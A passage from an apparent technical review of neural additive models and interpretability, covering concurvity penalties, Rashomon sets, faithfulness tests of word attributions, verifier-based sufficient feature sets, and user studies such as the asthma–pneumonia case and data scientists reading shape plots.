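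Siems and colleagues conclude that both penalties correctly identify the three features that matter. Those features do rank highest with either penalty, whereas the unpenalised NAM ranks $x_4$ and $x_2$ above $x_5$. But the concurvity penalty leaves $x_2$, which has no direct effect, with more than half the importance of $x_1$, and makes $x_5$ look about twice as important as it is. The L1 penalty gives importances much closer to the true ones while hardly reducing $R$.

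Low concurvity is the wrong target here because the true contributions are correlated. Both $x_5$ and $x_6$ depend on $x_3$, which gives their contributions a correlation of about 0.2. Even a model that recovered the true contributions perfectly would therefore be penalized for concurvity.

On Californian house prices, the penalty reduced $R$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical error from about $58,000 to $64,000. This is a sizeable loss of accuracy on top of what a separable model already loses on this dataset, although Siems and colleagues describe it as maintaining high accuracy. The importances varied less between runs, but for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude they fell into two clusters. This suggests that the model relied more on one feature of the pair in some runs and more on the other in the rest.

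### Uncorrelated but still arbitrary

Siems and colleagues prove that uncorrelated contributions cannot add up to a constant unless the contributions are themselves constant. They take this to rule out concurvity. The proof is correct, but it doesn't make the contributions unique. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both equal to a standard normal variable $x$, and $y = x$. Consider the contributions

$$c_1 = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2-1}{2\sqrt2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x^2-1}{2\sqrt2}.$$

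The two curves add up to $x$, so the prediction error is zero. Their covariance is $\tfrac14\operatorname{Var}(x) - \tfrac18\operatorname{Var}(x^2) = \tfrac14 - \tfrac28 = 0$, so the penalty is also zero. At $x = 2$ the contributions are 2.06 and −0.06, and at $x = -2$ they are 0.06 and −2.06. One copy gets nearly all the credit for high values and the other for low values, although nothing in the data supports this split. Swapping the two curves would be equally good, and so would many other splits.

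Something similar happened in the experiments. Siems and colleagues noted in an appendix that when the two features were identical, the penalised contributions were uncorrelated but still nonlinearly related.

Zhang and colleagues make this the centre of their criticism. Their example is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. As they increased the penalty, the NAM's contributions became less correlated but continued to depend on each other nonlinearly. They argue that this makes it hard to identify what either feature contributes on its own.

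The example is less useful as a test of recovery because it has no single correct pair of curves. Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as the downward slopes $-0.1x_1$ and $-0.1x_2$. An upward curve for $x_1$ would also be a reasonable summary, because increasing $x_1$ raises the output at a rate of 0.9 while $x_1$ is the smaller feature and lowers it at a rate of 0.1 otherwise, an average of +0.4.

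Siems and colleagues suggest also penalising nonlinear dependence, for instance with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. That would exclude the split above, but the choice between two copies of a feature would still be arbitrary, and the added penalty would push the model even further from the truth when the true contributions depend on each other. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, which is that their existing penalty removes many cancelling contributions but the remaining curves may not be the true ones.

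### Two opposite effects that cancel

Correlated features are not the only reason for misleading curves. Xiong and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with two independent features. One is a number $x_1$ between 0 and 1, and the other, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 with equal probability and acts like membership of one of two groups. The outcome is

$$y = x_1 - \tfrac12 + x_2\sin(4\pi x_1) + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each group follows a sine wave around the same rising line, but the waves are mirror images. A NAM has only one curve for $x_1$, so it averages the two groups. The waves cancel, and Xiong and colleagues found that the NAM learned a nearly straight line. The best curve for $x_2$ is flat, because the two groups have the same average outcome.

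The line describes the NAM exactly, but it describes neither group correctly. If $x_1$ rises from 1/8 to 3/8, the line and the prediction both rise by 0.25. In the data, the same change lowers the average outcome by 1.75 in one group and raises it by 2.25 in the other. A reader would also conclude that group membership is irrelevant, when it determines the direction of the effect.

The curve also depends on the size of each group. If a share $p$ of the cases has $x_2 = +1$, the best additive curve is $x_1 - \tfrac12 + (2p-1)\sin(4\pi x_1)$. The wave disappears when the groups are equal in size. When only 1% of cases have $x_2 = +1$, the curve is almost exactly right for the other 99% and badly wrong for that 1%. Two hospitals could therefore get very different curves if their patients have the same biology but the mix of groups differs. Xiong and colleagues tried shares of 50%, 25%, 5% and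 1%, and the additive model followed the majority more closely as the share fell.

The paper's own model, Neural Additive Experts, can switch between curves for $x_1$ depending on $x_2$, and it recovered both waves. With a hundredfold larger penalty on disagreement among the experts, the model became fully additive and no longer recovered either wave. The successful version could also have assigned the entire wave term to $x_2$ without changing its predictions, and the plot for $x_1$ would then show no waves.

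In this simulation, a reader could detect the problem from the large prediction error, since the line explains only 14% of the variance and noise accounts for less than 2%. Prediction error is a weaker warning sign when features are correlated. In a related simulation, Xiong and colleagues made $x_2$ increasingly predictable from $x_1$, and the NAM's error fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although the formula for the outcome stayed the same.

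### Recovering curves alongside an interaction

Thielmann and colleagues tested whether models can recover single-feature effects when the data also contain an interaction. They generated 25,000 cases in which the outcome was a sum of known curves, such as $3x$ and $\sin(5x)$, plus noise and the product of the features. They calculated the $R^2$ between each learned curve and the true one. With nine effects, the average was 0.30 for a classical GAM, 0.51 for a NAM, and between 0.76 and 0.83 for the three versions of their NAMformer, which combines single-feature curves with a transformer.

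They attribute the NAM's weaker results to the growing number of interactions. But they drew the features independently between 0 and 1, and a product of many such numbers is nearly always close to zero. With nine continuous features, the variance of the product is about 0.00005, compared with 0.75 for the single term $3x$. The true function is almost perfectly additive, so a GAM should fit it well.

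Its low score must have another cause, such as heavy noise or the scoring method. For example, a centred curve with the right shape for $3x$ would get an $R^2$ of −2 when compared with an uncentred true effect. The experiment also used independent features, so it did not test the effect of concurvity.

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports a more demanding simulation, in which models estimate how the effect of an exposure varies with its level and the time since it occurred. The neural model had the lowest error of five methods on three complicated true functions. On a simpler one, a tree-based method did better overall. As in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the best method depended on the shape of the true function, which is unknown for real data.

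### Showing many models instead of one

Since accuracy often cannot single out one set of curves, some researchers propose showing users the whole range of models that predict about equally well. This range is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, calculate it approximately for GAMs whose curves are step functions:

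1. Fit the best model and record its loss, including the penalties on its curves.
2. Set a limit slightly above that loss, for example 1% higher.
3. Write all the step heights of a model as one list of numbers, $\omega$. With fixed steps, the models within the limit form a convex region, which has no holes or dents.
4. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside the region, $(\omega-\omega_c)^\top Q\,(\omega-\omega_c) \le 1$, where $\omega_c$ is its centre and the matrix $Q$ sets its shape.

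The ellipsoid makes it quick to answer questions about all these models at once. In a diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important feature in every model in the set, so that conclusion does not depend on which model a researcher trains. The original curve for blood pressure jumped near 60. Zhong and colleagues found another model in the set whose curve fell steadily, so the jump was not necessary for good predictions.

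They also examined a sudden dip near 330 in the MIMIC-II curve for the PFratio, a measure of lung function. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 jumped downward at that point, and some of the others jumped upward. The affected step covers only 0.012% of the data, or about three patients, so changing its height hardly affects the loss. The many missing measurements recorded as 332 therefore probably fall in a different step, and this result does not settle how well the data support the drop at that value.

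The choice of limit matters a great deal, and its effect depends on the number of cases. Suppose the best model has an average loss of 0.3 on 10,000 cases. A model at the 1% limit then has a total log-likelihood 30 lower, so the observed outcomes are about ten trillion times less probable under it. The two models may be equally useful for prediction, but the best model is clearly the better description of the data. With 100 cases, the same limit would correspond to a factor of only 1.35, and the set could leave out many plausible models.

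For neural networks, even an approximate set is hard to obtain. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact set is generally intractable, and instead collects trained models whose loss is close to the best one found. This collection includes only models that the training procedure tends to reach. When Zhong and colleagues retrained GAMs on random subsets of the data, the resulting models were often too similar to represent the full set. The spread of curves in a NAM ensemble may therefore understate how much the curves could vary without affecting accuracy.

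The models in a Rashomon set can also all be wrong in the same way, because they are all of one type. In the simulation with two mirror-image waves, every NAM whose error is near the lowest possible has a nearly straight curve for $x_1$. Showing a thousand of them would make the line look well established. Adding a pairwise term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would reveal the waves.

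## Tests on trained models: whether contributions predict the model's behaviour

Testing whether a contribution is faithful requires only the model, not the simulation needed to test whether a curve is true. The tester removes a feature or changes its value, runs the model again, and compares the change in output with the stated contribution. If a word contributes +0.9 to a classifier's log-odds, deleting it should lower the log-odds by 0.9. Deleting several words should lower them by the sum of their contributions.

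This removal test has a formal version called Sensitivity-n, from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Let $R_i$ be the score of feature $i$, and $x_{-S}$ the input after removing the features in the set $S$. The scores pass for sets of size $n$ if

$$f(x) - f(x_{-S}) = \sum_{i\in S} R_i$$

for every set $S$ of $n$ features. Completeness is the case where $S$ contains all the features, so a method can be complete and still fail for every smaller set.

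Removing features one at a time is not enough, because several may carry the same evidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, by Pedro Brom, gives two examples from a classifier that identifies what a user is asking for. The classifier gave its chosen option a probability of 0.997 for a Portuguese request about the time difference between California and New York, and deleting the word "horária" removed nearly all of that probability. For a request to be notified about calendar events, it gave its chosen option a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision.

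### Why separable models pass

In a separable model, replacing the features in $S$ with reference values $r_i$ leaves every other term alone, so

$$f(x) - f(x_{-S}) = \sum_{i\in S}\bigl[c_i(x_i) - c_i(r_i)\bigr].$$

The model passes for sets of every size if each contribution is measured relative to the reference value. It can appear to fail if the contributions are centred, because those are measured relative to the average. Suppose previous admissions contribute +0.9 to a patient's log-odds, and the centred curve is at −0.4 for patients with no admissions. Setting the patient's admissions to zero then lowers the log-odds by 1.3, not 0.9. Drawing replacement values from the training data lowers them by 0.9 on average, because the centred curve averages zero over that data.

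Separable models always pass these tests, whatever their curves look like, because each feature contributes its own term to the sum. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of the same feature, the split $10x_1 - 7x_2$ is arbitrary, but it still correctly predicts what the model does when only one copy changes.

A context-dependent model has no such guarantee. In the toy sentiment classifier, "not good" scores −1.0 and "good" alone scores +0.9. If "not" alone scores −0.2, the test gives:

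| Words deleted | Sum of their contributions | Score before minus score after |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| "good" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| both | −1.0 | −1.0 |

No other pair of numbers would pass either. The single deletions require scores of −1.9 and −0.8, which add up to −2.7, but deleting both words changes the output by only −1.0. A list of scores can pass for every set only if the model's outputs for all partial versions of that input are additive. Any scores for a model that uses context will therefore fail for some sets, so it is useful to measure how large the errors are.

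The 2017 paper measures this by sampling 100 random sets for each input and set size, then correlating the summed scores with the changes in output. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the attribution methods had correlations near the maximum for almost every set size. The network therefore treated words almost independently, although it was not designed to be additive. For images, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) removes whole segments instead of single pixels, which greatly reduces the number of possible sets.

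Multiplying every contribution by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that a contribution of 0.9 means a change of 0.9 in the model's output.

### An additive head on a transformer

Brom tested whether a transformer can supply faithful word contributions if its last step is a sum. The model, Laya, reads a short request and five possible intents, such as setting a calendar event, and gives each intent a probability. It uses a multilingual encoder with 322 million parameters. Brom replaced its ordinary output head with one that computes a separate score for each token $t$ of the request and each option $j$:

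$$e_{t,j} = \mathrm{LN}(h_t)^\top U V^\top\, \mathrm{LN}(\tilde m_j), \qquad z_j = \text{bias} + \sum_t e_{t,j}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's vector for the token, and $\tilde m_j$ is the vector for the option when the request is empty. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce the two vectors to 64 numbers each, and the dot product of these reduced vectors is the token's contribution to that option. The bias does not depend on the request, so the request affects the total $z_j$ only through the sum of the token contributions.

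Brom trained both heads with the same recipe and three random seeds. The additive head's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 in Portuguese and from 0.59 to 0.71 in English, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for the ordinary head. On the same test requests, the additive head was on average 28.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary head in Portuguese and 31.8 points less accurate in English. Before fine-tuning, the original model already scored 0.73 in Portuguese and 0.82 in English.

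The additive head's probabilities were also less reliable. Brom applied a rule that lets a model decide a request alone only when its confidence is high enough for it to be right 95% of the time. With the additive head, the model decided 260 to 379 of every 1,000 requests and still missed the 95% target in 8% to 11% of trials. With the ordinary head, it decided nearly all of them and never missed the target.

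Additivity probably does not cause this loss. Many transformer classifiers apply a linear layer to the final vector of a single token, which amounts to a sum with one nonzero term, and they can be very accurate. The encoder could in principle do the same here by putting everything relevant into one token's vector. In one run, the additive head reached only 0.69 accuracy on its training data, so it was underfitting. The cause could be the design of the head or the training recipe.

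### Comparing the word scores with Shapley values

To measure the words' actual effect, Brom divided each request into at most eight units and ran the model on every subset of them. The units were single words or, in longer requests, groups of neighbouring words. Eight units have 256 subsets, few enough for Brom to compute exact Shapley values for the log-odds of the chosen option against the runner-up.

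Shapley values are a reasonable standard of comparison for this test. For other versions of Laya with ordinary heads, deleting units in order of their Shapley values lowered the log-odds faster than about 92% of all possible orders. The ranking of methods was also similar when Brom replaced words with unrelated ones instead of deleting them. Because a separable model's contributions equal its Shapley values, a head truly additive over words would have passed the test perfectly.

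The additive head failed the test, with an average rank correlation of 0.024 between its word scores and its own Shapley values across 770 Portuguese requests with at least five units. Randomly shuffling the scores within each request gives an average above 0.035 about 1% of the time, so the word scores were no better than a random ranking. In the median request, 69% of the evidence in the sum belonged to tokens that are not words, such as the end-of-text separator.

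The cause is that attention mixes the words before the head adds anything up. Suppose a request consists of "the" and "lights", followed by a separator. Only "lights" carries evidence, worth 2, and an attention layer replaces each vector with the average of all three:

1. Each of the three positions now holds 2/3. The head adds them up and gets 2, as it should.
2. The stated contributions are 0.67 for "the", 0.67 for "lights" and 0.67 for the separator.
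3. Deleting "the" leaves two positions that each hold 1, so the total is still 2.
4. Deleting "lights" leaves two positions that each hold 0, so the total falls to 0.

The two words have equal contributions, but one determines the output and the other has no effect. A third of the evidence is attributed to a token that the user didn't type. The sum over text positions is exact, but the vector the head receives at each position no longer represents only the word there.

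### Adding a penalised remainder

Brom also tried a less restrictive model that adds a non-additive remainder $r_j$, computed by the original head, to each option's additive total. During training, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average of $r_j^2$ pushes the remainder towards zero. To measure how much of the decision still comes from the additive totals, Brom calculated the additive share. This is the variance of the additive totals across the options, divided by that variance plus the variance of the remainder.

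With $\lambda = 0.01$, the additive share was 0.0003, so essentially the whole decision came from the remainder. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the share was 0.62, and accuracy was still 0.967 in Portuguese and 0.961 in English. With $\lambda = 1$, the share was at least 0.996 in all three runs, but accuracy was 3.7 points below the ordinary head's in Portuguese and 3.8 points below in English. Brom chose to repeat the $\lambda = 1$ setting after seeing its first result, so the evidence for it is exploratory.

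The head with the remainder therefore scored more than 20 points higher than the purely additive head, although the remainder supplies less than 1% of the variance. Such a small term can change only close decisions, so it seems unlikely to directly produce the whole gain. More likely, it helped training find a much better additive sum, which again suggests that additivity did not cause most of the original loss. Switching off the remainder after training would test this.

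The word scores also improved, but only slightly. Their correlation with the model's own Shapley values rose to 0.226, and 58% of the evidence still fell on tokens that are not words. An additive share of 0.996 is almost no evidence that the scores are faithful to words, because it describes a sum over positions rather than words, just as Steerling-8B's exact sum is over concepts.

Two post-hoc methods, occlusion and SLALOM, did much better on the ordinary head. Occlusion scores each word by the change in output when only that word is deleted. SLALOM fits the two-score model from the theory section.

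| Model and source of the word scores | Accuracy lost (Portuguese / English) | Correlation with the model's own Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Additive head, built-in contributions | 28.7 / 31.8 points | 0.024 |
| Additive head with remainder, built-in contributions | 3.7 / 3.8 points | 0.226 |
| Ordinary head, occlusion | none | 0.567 |
| Ordinary head, SLALOM | none | 0.840 |

Even SLALOM is unnecessary for such short requests, because computing the Shapley values exactly took a median of 64 runs of the model. But Shapley values still describe single words, and some of the model's behaviour depends on combinations of words. In Brom's tests of other versions of Laya, a fit with one term per unit and one per pair explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance across all subsets of a request.

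Word scores of any kind also explain only the difference from an empty request, and an empty request is not always neutral. After ordinary fine-tuning in Portuguese, Laya's choice for an empty request matched its choice for the full request in 42% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. It tended to pick the option that had been most common in training.

These experiments are strong evidence that an additive head does not automatically make a transformer's word scores faithful. They cover only one task, short inputs and one design of head, so they don't show that every context-dependent model would do as badly. Neural Additive Experts, where only the gate mixes features, might do better, as might a transformer with restricted attention or one trained to predict the effects of deletions.

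### The smallest set that guarantees a prediction

Separable models pass the removal test for every set of features, so their curves can also be used to answer harder questions about changing many features at once. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sufficient set of features. A set is sufficient if keeping its features at their current values preserves the predicted class, however the other features vary within a given range.

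A list of contributions does not supply such a set. Suppose a NAM approves a loan when the total is at least zero, and one applicant's total is 1.0 with a baseline of zero:

| Feature | Contribution | Lowest contribution in the range | Possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.5 | +1.4 | 0.10 |
| Recent applications | +0.1 | −0.85 | 0.95 |
| Debt | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.60 |

Income has by far the largest contribution, but keeping it fixed is not enough, because the other two features could lower the total by 1.55. Keeping only recent applications fixed is enough, since income and debt can lower the total by at most 0.70. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the feature with the smallest contribution. This can happen because sufficiency depends on how far each feature's curve falls near its current value, which the contribution does not measure.

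The method of Bassan and colleagues finds the smallest set with a neural network verifier, a program that proves whether a statement about a network holds for every input in a region. For a positive prediction, it works as follows:

1. For each feature, get rough upper and lower limits on the minimum of its curve within the range.
2. Ask the verifier whether the whole curve stays above the midpoint between these limits. The answer rules out half of the interval.
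3. Repeat step 2 for all features in parallel until the intervals for their possible drops no longer overlap. The features can then be ranked by possible drop.
4. Use binary search to find how many of the top features must stay fixed. At each step, the verifier checks whether fixing the top $m$ guarantees the prediction.

The ranking works because the worst case for a separable model is the sum of the worst cases for its curves. Swapping a fixed feature for one with a larger possible drop therefore reduces the total drop that the remaining features can cause, so the best set of $m$ features to fix is the top $m$. This requires each feature to vary independently within its own range, as in the experiments. If the features shared a limit on their total change, they could not all reach their worst values together.

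The number of whole-model checks in the final search grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 23 features need at most five checks. Trying every set would take more than eight million checks. Ranking the features also takes queries, but each involves only a small one-input network. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithm of the required precision. For example, narrowing an interval from 8 to 0.001 takes 13 halvings. In practice, Bassan and colleagues often needed only about three queries per feature.

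They compared their method with a greedy search, which starts with all the features and drops each one if the rest are still sufficient. The result of the greedy search depends on the order in which it tries the features. In the loan example, dropping recent applications first leaves income and debt, neither of which can then be dropped. The table shows the average set size and time over 50 inputs.

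| Method | Breast cancer (30 features) | Credit (20 features) | HELOC home loans (23 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| Greedy, fixed order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
| Greedy, ordered by sensitivity | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method was faster on two datasets but slower than both greedy searches on HELOC. On the credit data, the sensitivity-ordered search found sets almost as small as the new method's. On the breast cancer data, many greedy searches probably stopped early at the 600-second time limit, which would exaggerate the difference in size there.

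The set of features also depends on how much each feature is allowed to change. For the breast cancer data, the average set grew from 4.0 to 9.8 features when the maximum change in each normalised feature rose from 0.01 to 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the model's predictions, which were correct for 69% of cases in the HELOC data.

### Sampling and interactions

Bassan and colleagues argue that shape plots can mislead because the plotted points may miss a narrow dip in a curve. To test this, they replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The search then took only five to seven seconds and returned smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of the sets for credit and 25% for HELOC.

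Missed dips may not be the main reason. With 1,000 points across one feature's range, neighbouring points are about 0.001 apart in normalised units, so a dip would have to be extremely narrow to fall between them. Sampling also replaced the checks of the whole model, where 1,000 points cover very few of the possible combinations of feature values. A fairer test of shape plots would find the lowest sampled point of each curve separately and add up the results.

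When each feature has only a few possible values, a program can find each curve's exact minimum by checking them all, so no verifier is needed. Bassan and colleagues proved earlier that the smallest sufficient set can then be found in polynomial time. For NAMs with continuous inputs, they proved that even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. The logarithmic search reduces the number of these checks, but each one can still be slow.

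Interactions remove the property that makes the ranking work. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pair terms that share the feature $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so changing $x_2$ doesn't change the prediction. But adding up the worst case of each term gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the prediction could change.

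Refaeli and colleagues prove that, for some fixed interaction size, finding the smallest set of features to hold fixed is as hard as it is for an unrestricted network. The theorem does not establish whether pairwise interactions are enough to make the problem this hard. One of the two workarounds they propose is to accept the pessimistic sum of worst cases, which gives a valid guarantee but may keep more features fixed than necessary. This produced smaller sets than both greedy searches on only four of the nine datasets.

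The other is to limit which features interact, so that the pair terms form small groups that share no features. Each group then behaves like a single term in a separable model, and the search finds the true smallest set. These sets were smaller than the greedy ones on all nine datasets. For HELOC, they contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy searches. The restricted models were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than models with a term for every pair.

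## Use and user studies: what people learn from additive models

The contributions of a separable model correctly predict how its output changes, but people usually also want to use them to find mistakes in the model or to decide what to do for a patient.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

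Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that kept their risk low.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns might be hidden inside. They chose simpler models such as logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

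Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M of boosted trees, with ten pair terms, on one of the project's datasets (14,199 patients, 46 features). Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had not recognised those last two as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got care earlier or more aggressively.

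The plot for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range. The dataset apparently records normal heart rates as zero, which is the value for 91% of patients.

### Editing the model

Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the asthma term by either setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither repair changes any other term. Suppose asthma contributes −0.4 and a patient's other terms sum to −2.2. The predicted risk is then 6.9%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the risk to 10.0%, and redrawing it at +0.7 raises the risk to 18.2%.

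Setting the term to zero makes asthma neutral, although asthmatics who stay out of hospital are at much higher risk than other patients. Redrawing the term could fix this, but the right value can't be estimated from the data, because doctors rarely left such patients without intensive treatment. Patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so a medically correct edit would probably lower accuracy on the test set. The edit would also leave in place any part of the effect that training had assigned to a correlated feature, such as wheezing.

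Additive models have the advantage of being easier to edit than black boxes, but the editor's medical knowledge limits how good an edit can be.

### Why a contribution is not a causal effect

The asthma term describes how risk differed between patients who had already received their doctors' usual care, but an admission decision depends on what would happen to this patient at home. Caruana (2022) says in the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under normal care, so the prediction should include the effect of that care.

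A second model in the 2015 paper, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features, predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.93, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. Together they add about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of readmission by 4.7. The drugs are a sign of a cancer that may not be responding to treatment, so their contributions are not evidence that stopping the chemotherapy would keep this patient out of hospital.

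A feature's contribution also depends on which other features the model has. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining plots. The plot for asthma could therefore change even though asthma's effect on a patient's body stays the same.

A surprising curve isn't always dangerous. In the NAM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, AIDS lowers the predicted risk of death. Doctors told them this was probably correct. AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for being in intensive care, so patients admitted for it are likely to be in less danger than those admitted for another condition. The AIDS curve and the asthma curve look alike, so telling the harmless one from the dangerous one requires knowing how patients came to be in the data and what the hospital will do with the prediction.

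### Race and reoffending

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a NAM to predict reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. In its plot for race, Black defendants have a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. The researchers take this as a sign that the data may be racially biased, and propose setting the race curve to zero after training.

They advise against leaving race out from the start, because correlated features would then absorb its effect. This argument assumes that training assigns the effect to race, which it may not. In the sparse EBM of Chang and colleagues, for example, the race curve was already almost flat, so setting it to zero would barely change any racial differences in the predictions.

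The plot shows that this particular NAM uses race and how much, which a black box would not reveal so directly. It can't show why the recorded rates differ. If police arrest Black residents more often for the same behaviour, for instance, a model trained on the records could learn the difference in policing as a difference in risk.

A second version of the model had separate outputs for men and women. The race curve for men, who make up 81% of the data, looked much like the original. The model predicted lower risk for Black women than for Black men, but higher risk for white and Hispanic women than for men of the same group. Charge severity mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. The AUC for women rose from 0.716 to 0.723, but the spread between test sets was about 0.02, so accuracy is little help in judging whether these differences are real.

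### Treatment benefits for COVID-19

The riskiest plots in the NAM paper are those for COVID-19. Agarwal and colleagues used records of more than 3,000 patients and had a NAM set the parameters of a second model, which predicts the risk of death given the treatments a patient received. Each curve therefore shows how a treatment's estimated benefit varies with one patient feature.

One such feature is the ratio of two types of white blood cell, a marker of inflammation. As it rises, the estimated benefits of anticoagulants and of anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen fall, while the benefit of glucocorticoids rises slightly. Agarwal and colleagues find this medically plausible, since glucocorticoids are the stronger treatment for inflammation.

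But this is the asthma problem again, with the treatment itself as the feature. Suppose doctors gave anticoagulants to most patients with mild inflammation but, among those with severe inflammation, only to patients with dangerous clots. Severely inflamed patients on the drug would then die more often than those not on it, and the curve would show a falling benefit even if the drug worked equally well for everyone. A plausible biological explanation can't rule this out, and the paper reports no comparison with a randomised trial, which could.

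In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues warn that NAMs are not causal models and that their plots don't show what would happen if someone lowered a patient's fever. The warning applies equally to curves labelled as treatment benefits, which are hypotheses to test in a trial.

### The errors nobody found

The pneumonia case shows that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern, but not how often readers catch such patterns. Published cases include only the errors that researchers found, so we don't know how many they missed.

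Caruana (2017) asks which other bad patterns the neural networks of the 1990s might have learned that the rule learner missed. The same question applies to additive models. The researchers already knew the asthma pattern well when they trained the GA²M, so finding it again was not a blind test. The patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain are better evidence because they were new. The 2022 slides add a history of heart disease to the list of conditions that seem to lower risk. The researchers may have known about this pattern earlier, since the 2015 paper had no space to discuss every term, but nobody can say whether the list is now complete.

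All these examples also come from past records. Neither the pneumonia paper nor the NAM paper tests whether decisions turn out better when a hospital, court or lender uses the model.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Working out how many errors people miss requires data whose errors are known in advance. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, set up such a test with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six of them used a GAM and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The data came from the US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Kaur and colleagues built in six problems and asked a question about each one:

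| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but meant for today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

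The first four are defects in the data, the kind of problem shape plots are supposed to reveal. Participants noticed them in 11 of 44 chances, or a quarter of the time, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also pointed them to the affected feature, such as age, which nobody would have done in ordinary work.

They were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user who saw the artificial spike at age 38 wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

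Kaur and colleagues followed this up by surveying 197 data scientists, each randomly assigned to see GAM or SHAP plots. About half saw the real plots, while the rest saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, were more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. They also doubted the model more when the names were rearranged. This is the best evidence that additive models have an advantage for actual readers, although the plots differed in design as well as in method.

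The rest of the survey is discouraging for both tools. Only 1.9% of participants could accurately say what the score axis of a feature's plot represented, and 48% didn't understand it at all. Rearranging the names made people less confident in the model but had no significant effect on whether they thought it was ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two thirds rated its readiness for deployment above neutral. People with more machine-learning experience gave lower ratings. The survey had no group without plots, so it can't show whether the plots made people more or less careful.

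### Doctors reading risk curves

Doctors would have to catch another problem like the asthma one. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested 12 doctors at a German university hospital. The researchers trained a GA²M to predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records and picked eight of its 68 plots, including four that contradicted medical knowledge and four that agreed with it. After a ten-minute video, each doctor read values from the plots, judged statements about them as true or false, and decided which plots the model should keep.

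The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Guessing would score 50%, so this is equivalent to knowing the answer to two thirds of the statements and guessing the rest. Specialists did best, at 89%, and junior doctors worst, at 78%. The typical doctor felt "certain" of having understood a plot. Accuracy may be lower across all of a model's plots, because the researchers left out some of the most confusing ones.

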